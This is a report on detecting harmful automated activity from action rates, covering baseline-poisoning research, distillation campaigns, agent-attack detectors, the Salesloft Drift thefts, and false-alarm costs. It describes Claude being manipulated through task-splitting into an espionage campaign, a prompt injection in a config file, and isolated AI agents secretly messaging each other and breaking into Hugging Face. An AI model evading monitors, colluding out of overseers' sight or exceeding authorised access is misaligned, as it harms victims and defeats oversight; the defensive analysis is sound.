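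Failed logins are convenient to add up across a site because legitimate users produce few of them. Someone copying data through permitted reads may produce no failures, so a team would need a different site-wide measure, such as the number of different customer files that all accounts together open in a day.

#### Extraction of model outputs through 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case of divided activity. It reports that three other AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, collected outputs from Anthropic's model Claude to train their own models. Companies commonly use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service. The campaigns generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

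Each request could look harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. The pattern became visible when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Here, counting requests by type is equivalent to counting by object.

In the DeepSeek campaign, identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked the accounts. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic used some of these signals to identify who was behind the accounts, which is a separate question from whether the accounts were linked.

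Dividing the traffic made detection harder. Moonshot AI used hundreds of accounts of different types, which Anthropic says hid their coordination. Companies reselling access to Claude also ran large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

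All of this comes from Anthropic, which is describing its competitors. Anthropic doesn't say how many innocent accounts its detection tools flagged or how much a typical customer uses the model, so it's hard to judge how many of the 24,000 accounts a per-account limit would have caught. The case does show that a company can link accounts on a large scale if it holds payment details, addresses and request data for all of them.

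Holding and combining that data is the method's main drawback. A company that only wanted to count requests must also record who pays for whom and who connects from where. Shared traits also produce false links. One company card may pay for 500 employees' accounts, and a whole university may appear to use a handful of internet addresses. A team that treats either group as a single actor needs a baseline for the group, because the group will exceed any limit meant for one person. Requiring two or three shared traits reduces the false links but also misses some real ones.

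### When the baseline learns the harmful activity

A detector that regularly updates its baseline can come to treat harmful activity as normal. If an actor takes 5% more actions each week, no week looks unusual next to the one before, but after a year the weekly count is over twelve times its original level.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured how gradually increasing traffic affected a detector for a large computer network. The detector learned the usual pattern of traffic across the network's links and flagged departures from it. After learning from clean data, it missed 4% of simulated attacks that flood a victim with traffic. After traffic on the affected route had grown by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed 50%.

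The detector in these tests relearned its model every week from the previous week's traffic, leaving out whatever it had flagged. It flagged too little of the gradual growth for this defence to help.

The 50% figure shouldn't be applied to other detectors. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) simulated the multi-week traffic because real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. The detector also learned from variation across many links at once, unlike an average of one actor's hourly counts. Their proposed defence replaces variance with a measure based on medians, so that extreme values count for less. The contaminated data had little effect on this version, which performed about as well as the original on clean data. However, even a median moves once a rise fills more than half of the past windows.

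How fast a baseline can shift depends on how much history it includes. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a detector that compares new data with the average of past data. If the average covers a fixed number of recent points, each new point can move it by up to the same amount, so the shift grows in proportion to the amount of harmful data. If the average covers all past data, each new point moves it less than the last, and the amount of harmful data needed grows exponentially with the shift.

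Suppose a detector has four weeks of history and someone wants to move its average by five times the distance that would raise an alarm. This takes at least 20 weeks if the detector uses a moving four-week average, and over 11 years if it keeps all its data. But Kloft and Laskov point out that a baseline that nobody can move quickly also adapts slowly when the actor's legitimate work changes.

They show that the shift also has a strict upper bound if the attacker controls only a limited share of the data, or if the operator steps in when false alarms become too frequent. Neither condition protects a baseline built from one actor's own counts, because a thief using an account can influence all of that account's new activity. A detector that flags only high counts also raises fewer alarms as the baseline rises, so the operator gets no warning.

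One remedy is to keep a second baseline from a fixed reference period, such as a month that the team has reviewed, and never update it automatically. A count that grows 5% a week passes three times the reference level in week 23. If the team uses a tighter limit of 1.5 times for weekly totals, the count passes it in week 9. The second baseline needs little extra storage, but the tighter limit will also trigger an alarm for every actor whose work legitimately grows by half, and someone must check the reason and approve a new reference period.

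Another option is to cap how fast the baseline may rise. If it can rise by at most 2% a week, it can't quite triple within a year, whatever the actor does. Under the same 5% growth, the count passes three times the capped baseline in week 38. That is later than with a fixed reference, but the capped baseline makes less work for the team when growth is slow and legitimate. After a sudden legitimate change, a baseline that has to double takes 35 weeks to catch up, so the team needs a way to lift the cap by hand and a record of who did so and why.

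The team can also compare each actor with similar actors. If one support agent's count has doubled over six months while the counts of twenty others doing the same job have stayed level, the difference is visible even though the agent's own baseline has risen too. This partly restores the condition that Kloft and Laskov need, since a thief who controls one of 21 agents supplies only a small share of the group's data. The comparison requires the company to record who does which job, and it raises alarms for people and agents whose work is unusual for good reasons. It also fails when the cause affects the whole group. If someone tampers with a tool that all 21 agents use, their counts rise together and none stands out, but all of them would exceed a limit based on a fixed reference period.

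## What experiments and incidents show about the rate signal

Most of the evidence so far comes from network scans and password guessing, where researchers could count failed connections and logins. Much less covers AI agents, or thieves who copy data through permitted reads. A case supports rate-based detection only if the access rules permitted the actions and their unusual rate raised the alarm. The time to detection also matters, since a thief may need only a few minutes.

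### Altered tool calls

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers to tell attacked agent sessions from harmless ones. The main dataset is a public benchmark with 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions, covering tasks such as setting alarms, managing files and searching a database. The attacks are synthetic. In about 82% of them, the benchmark's designers altered both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool sent back, and in the rest they altered only one. An altered input might contain a different file path, and an altered output might misreport the result of a safety check.

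Some classifiers used only metadata about each call, namely the tool's name, a number computed from the inputs, and the length of the response. Others used the content, as numerical summaries of the text of the inputs and responses. Zavrak measured each classifier by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

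The result depended heavily on how Zavrak split the sessions between training and testing. The table gives the scores for one type of neural network.

| Information used | Same tasks in training and testing | New tasks in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier that has seen a task can learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. On new tasks, classifiers using metadata did only a little better than guessing. A company that tested such a detector on its training tasks would therefore greatly overestimate how well it would work on new ones.

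The best classifier on new tasks combined many decision trees and used only content. It scored 0.975 and caught 92.7% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 7.1%. On a second benchmark, where half the sessions had at most two or three tool calls, the same method caught 64.3%, with a false alarm rate of 27.4%. On the main benchmark, content was a weak signal when only a tool's input had changed. In one test, a neural network that read the content caught 36.8% of the 57 such attacks.

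Zavrak concludes that metadata alone is ineffective for agent traffic, but the study didn't test counts or timing. The metadata contained no times. The classifiers used only the average and maximum of each feature across a session's calls, so a session with 500 identical calls would look almost the same as one with five. Response length was the closest feature to a measure of volume, but Zavrak capped it at 10,000 characters, and both a long web page and a copied customer table would reach that cap.

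The attacks were also unlikely to change the number of calls. If someone replaces one file path with another, the agent still reads one file. The score of 0.64 therefore shows that a detector that doesn't use the content of calls is bad at finding altered ones, but it doesn't measure how well a detector would find an agent that makes 500 catalogue calls instead of five.

The content scores may be somewhat too high. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, but the attacked ones all came from a single model, GLM-4-Flash. As Zavrak acknowledges, a classifier that reads the responses could partly be recognising that model's style. The detector also works only after a session has ended, which is fine for an audit but too late to stop an agent from copying files during the session.

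### Calls in the wrong order

A count also leaves out the order of the calls. *TraceAegis* learns from normal runs which tools follow each other and under what conditions, then flags runs that depart from these patterns. The two agents built to test it have fixed workflows. One reads a patient's symptoms and recommends a hospital department, and the other handles purchasing requests for a car manufacturer.

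The researchers generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs contained a sequence of calls that never occurred in normal work, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half followed a normal sequence that made no sense in context, such as sending a patient with back pain to the psychiatry department.

The detector uses a language model to write and check its rules. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 96% of the abnormal runs at the clinic and 93% in purchasing, with precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 97% and 93%. The paper gives no false alarm rates, but its precision and accuracy figures fit a test with 300 normal runs per agent. The detector would then have flagged about 10 of those runs (3%) at the clinic and 21 (7%) in purchasing. With Gemma, a smaller model, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 36% at the clinic.

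Counting calls would have done little to detect the abnormal runs here. Normal clinic runs averaged 4.7 calls, while abnormal runs averaged 3.4 when the sequence was unfamiliar and 6.6 when it was familiar. A limit of three times the normal average, about 14 calls, would probably have missed most runs in both abnormal groups.

The designers also ran the detector on an agent that a technology company uses to look for software vulnerabilities, while the company's own testers attacked the agent. The detector caught 132 of 140 crafted departures from the normal sequence. In one, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking the running program instead of afterwards. The agent still went through its usual five stages, so a count of stages would have been normal.

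These results come from conditions that favour the detector. The researchers who designed it also built the benchmark's abnormal runs, which break the same two properties that the detector checks. The benchmark's agents also follow a set procedure, whereas a general coding agent can sensibly do its work in many orders.

A check on the order of actions probably has the opposite weakness to a count of them. *TraceAegis* splits each run into short sequences and checks whether each one is familiar. An agent that repeats one familiar lookup 5,000 times might well pass, because every sequence would be familiar, though the paper doesn't test this.

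### How much harmless agents explore

A reconnaissance alarm has to allow for how much agents read and search in ordinary work. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, studied 347 runs of a general-purpose agent over eight days, classifying each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying in order to predict which tasks would fail. The data contain no labelled attacks, so they can't be used to measure how well an alarm detects them, but they give an idea of the false alarms to expect.

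Exploring made up 46.6% of all steps. Three exploring steps in a row occurred in 143 runs, and 94.4% of those succeeded, slightly more than the 92.5% for all runs. Deng also built a system that warns the agent if it seems stuck. One of its rules fired after a set number of exploring steps in a row, at first 8 and later 12. The rule fired in 146 of the 246 runs in which the system was active, and 98.6% of those 146 runs succeeded.

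Used as a reconnaissance alarm, the same rule would flag 59% of this agent's runs, nearly all of them successful. A rule against long runs would do no better. Deng had planned one for runs of 12 steps or more, but switched it off because 97.4% of the runs with over 15 steps succeeded.

Deng also tried to detect failed runs as anomalies, using eight features such as the number of steps and the share of recent activity spent exploring. The best detector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of failures caught, was 0.17. Flagging every run would have scored 0.14, since 26 of the 347 runs failed.

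The meaning of a long search also differs between agents. In 2,000 public runs of another coding agent, the longest unbroken series of exploring steps averaged 11.0 in unsolved tasks and 4.8 in solved ones. In those runs, a long search was a sign that the agent couldn't find what it needed, so a detector that treats long searches as reconnaissance would mostly catch struggling agents.

### The Salesforce exports of August 2025

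Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connection uses access tokens, which let one program use another on a company's behalf. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy data out of many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google said the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August and involved no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google also told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

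The tokens were valid, so Salesforce's access rules permitted what the thieves did with them. The rules could not detect that the tokens were stolen.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline accurate to the second. The table shows the requests from that timeline, except logins.

| Date | What the intruder did | Requests listed |
|---|---|---|
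| 12 August | Listed the types of data stored | 1 |
| 13 August | Listed them again, looked up how support cases are structured, ran a broad query on them | 4 |
| 14 August | Counted accounts, contacts and users, looked at how the support team works, checked the system's usage limits | 8 |
| 16 August | Counted the support cases | 1 |
| 17 August | Counted the cases again, copied their text in one bulk job, deleted the job | 3 |

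The timeline may be missing a few queries, but the reconnaissance was still very quiet, with no more than four listed requests in any hour. An alarm set low enough to catch that would probably go off whenever the chatbot had a few visitors. The export was a single job that ran for three minutes and 22 seconds, a real example of the single export command mentioned in the first section.

A limit on volume would have been more likely to work. Cloudflare doesn't say how many cases the job copied or how many the Drift connection normally read. But a website chatbot has little reason to read the text of every support case in three minutes, so the volume was probably far above normal. With a count of records that updated every minute, the alarm would still have come late, leaving someone about two minutes to revoke the token.

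Defenders had more time to catch the intruder in the days before the export, but the warning signs then had little to do with rate. The intruder used the chatbot's credential to list every type of data in the account, which the chatbot had probably never done. The requests came from rented cloud servers, and some carried the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A detector that flagged new kinds of request or new locations could have raised an alarm on 12 August, five days before the theft.

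The intruder also looked up the limits on how many requests the system accepts. Cloudflare believes the intruder did this to learn how to avoid detection. If so, knowing the limits helped the intruder plan an export that would stay within them.

Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, eleven days after the first login and six days after the export. Cloudflare's account of the incident doesn't mention any alarm from the company's own systems. Salesloft had posted a public notice about a security issue in Drift on 20 August, twelve days after the earliest known thefts. On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) added in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves had also obtained tokens for Drift's email connection.

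The public record doesn't show what raised the first alarm. Salesforce told Jones, a reporter at The Register, that it had detected "unusual activity" where Drift was connected to its platform, which could refer to the volume of data, the unfamiliar addresses or something else. Salesforce was better placed than its customers to notice a pattern, because each customer could see only its own export, while Salesforce could in principle see the same application exporting data from hundreds of companies within ten days. It isn't publicly known whether Salesforce noticed this.

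### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases.

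The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, as each step of an attack can when a permission check evaluates one action at a time.

Which actions were permitted depends on the system. Anthropic's systems accepted the requests to Claude as they would any other customer's. The victims had not permitted anyone to exploit flaws in their systems, so this method isn't meant for that part of the campaign. But once Claude had logged in with a stolen password, the victim's access rules allowed it to do whatever the real account holder could. In one typical operation, Claude logged in to a database, worked out its structure, extracted account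 details and downloaded the results. This took between two and six hours, with 5 to 20 minutes of human work. A victim who counted records by the hour would have had some chance of noticing before the end.

At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. Anthropic's public summary first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day. At two requests per second, 3,000 requests take 25 minutes, while at the rate first published they would have taken a second or two.

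A person typing can't make several requests a second, as Anthropic points out, but that rate isn't necessarily unusual for software. Twenty agents, each making the seven requests a minute that Zheng and colleagues measured, together make more than two a second. The operators ran instances of Claude in groups against several targets at once, so each instance may have worked at an ordinary pace. In that case, only the group's combined rate would have looked exceptional, and Anthropic could have measured it only after linking the accounts or sessions.

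Anthropic says only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Of the three incidents, this one comes closest to a success for the rate signal, but "sustained" is ambiguous. It could refer to the number of requests, how long they continued, or suspicious content that kept appearing until it passed some limit. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, which suggests that its monitoring relies heavily on content, though it may not have done so in this case.

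Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown. It says the deception worked long enough for the operators to launch their campaign. After first detecting the operation, Anthropic took ten days to map its full extent.

Counts helped Anthropic during the investigation. It used the pace, volume and pattern of requests to estimate that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, so Anthropic concluded that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

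Those measurements are good evidence of automation but much weaker evidence of harm. A legitimate security firm using agents to test a client's defences could produce the same pace and the same imbalance between input and output. The operators' cover story was that they were doing this kind of testing, and request counts alone couldn't have disproved it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

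Hugging Face had not authorised the agents to enter its systems, so the break-in isn't a case of permitted actions adding up to harm. An intrusion detector is the right tool for that. The messages are more relevant here, because each one may have been a harmless-looking write to a place the agents could reach. Nobody had approved the board, but the technical access rules may still have allowed the agents to write to it.

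The 1,200 agents posted 70,000 items, an average of 58 each. If they did so over the three days of the attack, 11 to 13 July, each agent averaged less than one post an hour, which no sensible limit per agent would catch. This is a rough estimate, because the traffic may have covered a different period and was probably uneven. A count for the whole board would have stood out much more, as in the earlier cases where counting by object revealed activity divided among many accounts.

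Agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages, so the first one is already a reason to investigate, and a rate wasn't really needed here. Catching that message takes a rule about who may communicate with whom and a log that covers the place where they do it.

The message count comes from an investigation after the attack, so it isn't evidence that the volume of messages raised an alarm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI reports that it found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

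### The evidence for rate alone

The network-scanning experiments described earlier are still the best evidence for detection without inspecting content. But much of their success depended on failed connections, so they provide little evidence of how well counting successful reads would work.

None of these studies or incidents provides a comparable result for AI agents. The 2025 espionage campaign is the only case in which the amount of activity may have triggered the alarm, and Anthropic doesn't report what limit the activity crossed or how many harmless customers also crossed it. This evidence doesn't show that counting fails on agents, because Zavrak and *TraceAegis* tested attacks that had little effect on the number of calls.

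Researchers could run a fair trial with fairly little effort. They could take timestamped logs of harmless agent sessions and add thefts at different speeds, from one bulk export to a few extra records an hour. They could then compare a detector that uses only counts, volumes and times with one that reads the content and one that uses both. Zavrak's results show that the test should use different tasks from the training data, and Deng's suggest that it should include many long, exploratory sessions that are harmless.

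Counting actions and reading their content can also work together. Anthropic had to read the prompts in the extraction campaigns against Claude to see that they belonged together, and count them to see that they were more than ordinary questions.

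## False alarms and what they cost

A trial like that would measure a detector's false alarm rate, the share of harmless windows that raise an alarm. The people who answer the alarms care more about precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be harmful activity. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless window in a thousand can still have very low precision, because harmful windows are rare.

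Let p be the share of windows that are harmful, d the share of harmful windows that raise an alarm (the detection rate), and f the false alarm rate. Out of N windows, N · p · d raise real alarms and N · (1 − p) · f raise false ones, so

precision = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f).

By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real depends on the rate of harm p, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. When harm is rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so half of the alarms are real only if f is as small as p · d.

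*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the formula to a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Axelsson assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records, so two records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches all of them, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of about 66%. At 1 in 1,000, precision is around 2%. The detection rate matters much less. If it falls from 100% to 70% while the false alarm rate stays at 1 in 100,000, precision falls from 66% to 58%.

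Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms, and less on how well it recognises intrusions. In the tests he reviewed, detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude above what his example required. He acknowledged that his probabilities were assumptions and noted that someone using a stolen identity might affect far more than ten records. A larger number of affected records helps a detector that counts actions, because it makes one decision about a whole hour of activity and so has fewer chances to be wrong.

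### Alarms from 2,000 agents

A company that checks 2,000 agents every hour judges 48,000 windows a day. Suppose harmful bursts occur once every ten days and the detector catches 90% of them, which gives an average of 0.09 real alarms a day. The next table shows what happens at different false alarm rates if an analyst needs 15 minutes to dismiss each false alarm.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Work on false alarms a day |
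|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 480 | 0.02% | 120 hours |
| 0.1% | 48 | 0.2% | 12 hours |
| 0.01% | 4.8 | 1.8% | 72 minutes |
| 0.001% | 0.48 | 16% | 7 minutes |
| 2 in a million | 0.1 | 48% | 1.5 minutes |

At 0.1%, the analysts spend about 133 hours dismissing over 500 false alarms for each real one. Catching every harmful burst instead of 90% would barely change the precision, while halving the false alarm rate would double it.

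Many thresholds in use would have a false-alarm rate above 0.1%. With the overdispersed counts from earlier, a limit of 60 calls an hour, three times a baseline of 20, would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day across the 2,000 agents.

A false alarm rate of 2 in a million is also hard to verify. If the windows are independent, a team would need about 1.5 million harmless windows with no alarms to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. That is a month of data from all 2,000 agents.

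In the 0.01% row, reviewing alarms takes 72 minutes a day, which an analyst can easily spare, but 98% of the alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether someone who has dismissed 50 consecutive alarms will still examine the next one properly.

### What false alarms do to analysts

Axelsson believed that operators would soon learn to ignore every alarm if precision was low, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate. His evidence came from studies of settings such as power stations and paper mills, not from experiments on intrusion detection. He took these studies to suggest that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false.

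Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested part of this idea on 51 volunteers at a university. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about logins by the same user from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. For one group 25 of the alarms were real, and for the other 7 were. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

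| Median result | 25 real alarms in 50 | 7 real alarms in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on to a senior analyst | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Volunteers who saw more false alarms took 40% longer. The difference in real alarms caught wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that they missed more attacks.

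The fall from 80% to 33% mostly reflects the mix of real and false alarms rather than worse judgement. If the volunteers with 7 real alarms had judged alarms exactly as well as the others did, then by the formula above, about 39% of the alarms they passed on would have been real. Both groups gave the right answer about three-quarters of the time.

The experiment lasted less than an hour, so it can't show how months of false alarms affect someone. Even in the harder condition, one alarm in seven was real, compared with fewer than one in 500 for the 2,000 agents. Layman and Roden mention an earlier study of phishing emails that did find worse detection, but only when 99% of the warnings were false.

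Real security teams can face even lower precision. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's monitoring produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. If the centre's nine-person security team divided 24,000 alerts equally, each person would have about 11 seconds per alert in an eight-hour day.

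The team doesn't read every alert. Since 2020 a router has handled some automatically, for example by blocking the address involved. A single incident can also produce many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder used a compromised server to make 1,069 login attempts on other machines, and the monitoring tool raised 1,069 alerts. Merging these into one case would save a lot of work without hiding anything.

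Yang and colleagues classed at least 27% of the alerts as failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly match an event with a legitimate explanation. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed practitioners, who attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. Better statistics can't remove these alarms, because legitimate work such as a large backup does produce a burst of actions.

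Analysts who can't keep up start to skip alarms. The security company Vectra AI reported in 2023 that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't act on 67% of them, according to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026). The teams said 83% of the alerts were false. Vectra sells products meant to reduce this burden, so it has an interest in high numbers.

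Analysts can sensibly skip the types of alarm that harmless local activity usually explains. But *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, warns that overloaded analysts also suppress whole classes of alerts and skim the rest by severity, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use. Ignoring alerts can have serious consequences. Yang and colleagues recall that before the data breach at the American retailer Target, the company's security tools raised alerts that its analysts didn't act on.

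### False alarms about AI agents

Snowflake's 2026 review of 610 flagged agent sessions gives an idea of the precision to expect with agents. As mentioned earlier, 21 sessions were real detections and 561 were authorised work. Reviewers left the other 28 unresolved, 2 as candidate detections and 26 because they needed more context. Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved session was a real detection.

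Most of the sessions the detector flagged were legitimate jobs that looked risky, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, even though it reads whole sessions and not just counts. Some of the 21 confirmed cases were attempts that other controls had already blocked.

Snowflake says these results don't measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied conservative criteria. They also don't show how a rate-based detector would perform. A detector that flags only extreme bursts might have higher precision than one that looks for every kind of cyber misuse, but it would miss most of what the broader detector finds.

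Snowflake also ran the detector on about 12,000 sessions from a control group of engineers. It flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had stopped a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by software development that resembled mapping a network. One real case in three is much better than 21 in 610, but three people are too few to establish a rate.

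In production, the detector processes about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or up to about 36 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 36 sessions takes nine hours.

Fifteen minutes may be optimistic. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports on a survey published in November 2026 by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring. Just over half of the respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly. At four hours each, 48 alarms a day would occupy 24 full-time analysts. However, the four-hour figure covers anomalies of all kinds, not just those involving agents. It also includes the time spent fixing real problems, so dismissing a false alarm should usually take less.

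IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports on a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents, though about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at keeping baselines for agents. The respondents were judging their own employers, and the survey didn't test whether the baselines worked. One security chief told Help Net Security that an agent active for only 30 seconds is hard to audit, because the team may see its network traffic but not know which agent produced it.

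### Costs to the people flagged

A false alarm also burdens the person or agent it concerns. If the company suspends an agent at every alarm, 48 false alarms a day across 2,000 agents interrupt each agent about once every six weeks on average. An interruption may last only a few minutes, but a job that stops halfway can take hours to repair. For example, an agent that has sent 300 of 500 invoices can't start again from the beginning without sending the first 300 twice.

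False alarms interrupt people with irregular work more often than people who do the same thing every day. A healthcare security leader told Help Net Security about authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A detector that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious would flag these users nearly every time they came back to do their job.

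For an employee, an alarm can also lead to an accusation. At a precision of 0.2%, a manager who treats alarms as evidence of theft will be wrong about 499 people out of 500. Snowflake tells its reviewers to treat a finding as a starting point for investigation, not a conclusion about anyone's intent, and requires them to give a reason for each decision. These rules protect the employee only if the manager sees the reviewer's decision as well as the alarm.

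Monitoring reduces privacy even for people it never flags, because the company records what everyone does. Reducing false alarms usually requires recording more. To recognise that a burst of actions is part of the annual audit, a detector needs data on who is working on the audit, what they asked their agent to do and perhaps who approved it. With that data, the company is less likely to accuse employees falsely, but it also learns much more about their working day.

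The law may not allow such monitoring. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, the most common barrier to detecting harm by insiders was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, cited by 46% (Help Net Security, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026).

### Setting the threshold by its costs

A precision of 0.2% may still be worth accepting if missing a theft costs much more than a false alarm does. Let q be the probability that a particular window is harmful, given its count. Staying silent has an expected cost of q times the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − q times the cost of a false alarm. The detector should therefore raise an alarm when

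q · C(miss) > (1 − q) · C(false alarm).

Suppose a missed theft costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $25, the price of 15 minutes of an analyst's time. An alarm is then worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 0.025%, or one in 4,000. Over ten days with the 2,000 agents, 480 false alarms cost $12,000, and the detector prevents an average loss of $90,000.

But if each alarm also suspends an agent, and a false suspension costs $500 in lost work, the 480 false alarms cost at least $240,000 and the company would be better off without the detector. A milder response would make false alarms cheaper, so the choice of threshold depends on what happens after an alarm.

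The same rule can be used to choose a limit on the count. Harmless windows outnumber harmful ones by about 480,000 to 1 in this example. By Bayes' theorem, the detector should raise an alarm when a count is more than

480,000 · C(false alarm) / C(miss)

times as likely in a harmful hour as in a harmless one. This is the likelihood ratio from the sequential test, with a limit based on costs instead of error rates. At $25 per false alarm the ratio has to exceed 120, and at $500 it has to exceed 2,400.

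We can convert these ratios into numbers of calls by assuming that every agent averages 20 calls an hour, with counts overdispersed as before, and that a harmful hour is equally likely to contain any number of calls from 1 to 1,000.

| Cost of a false alarm | Limit in calls an hour | False alarms | Harmful bursts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 123 | 4.7 a day | 88% | 1.8% |
| $500 | 157 | 1 every four days | 84% | 27% |

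Raising the limit by about a quarter cuts false alarms by 95%, while the detector misses only four more harmful bursts in every hundred. This works because large bursts rarely happen by chance. Planned jobs still cause false alarms, since a backup that makes 5,000 calls exceeds both limits. If the 2,000 agents run two such jobs a day between them, precision at the higher limit falls from 27% to below 4%, and raising the limit further hardly helps.

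The loss from a miss is the hardest number to estimate, and it should include only what an alarm would have prevented. If a thief copies the whole database in three minutes and an analyst reads the alarm an hour later, catching the theft may save very little. The security team may also set the threshold without bearing all its effects, because it sees the hours it spends itself, while the departments whose agents it suspends lose the work.

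Sometimes the best choice is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long a company should wait after an alarm before acting, when most alarms are false. The best policy is often hard to carry out, so the paper also offers a simpler one, which did better in simulations than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting suits thefts that take days, but a fast script may finish the theft before the company acts.

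### Exceptions for planned jobs

The most direct way to avoid alarms about backups and migrations is to register them with the detector in advance. Snowflake tried something similar with its security testers, whose job is to attack the company's own systems. Over three weeks and about 6,000 sessions, its detector found potentially risky activity by every tester. Once it took into account what each tester was allowed to do, it raised no alerts. The published result doesn't show whether it would have caught a tester who went beyond those limits.

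Exceptions to detection rules tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years after being added. People have a strong reason to add an exception while false alarms are arriving, but removing one requires someone to find out why it was added and whether anything still depends on it.

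Attackers can also exploit exceptions. Of the exceptions based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would cover any program given a suitable file name, which requires no special permissions. If a rule ignores everything called "backup.exe", an attacker can give that name to a script.

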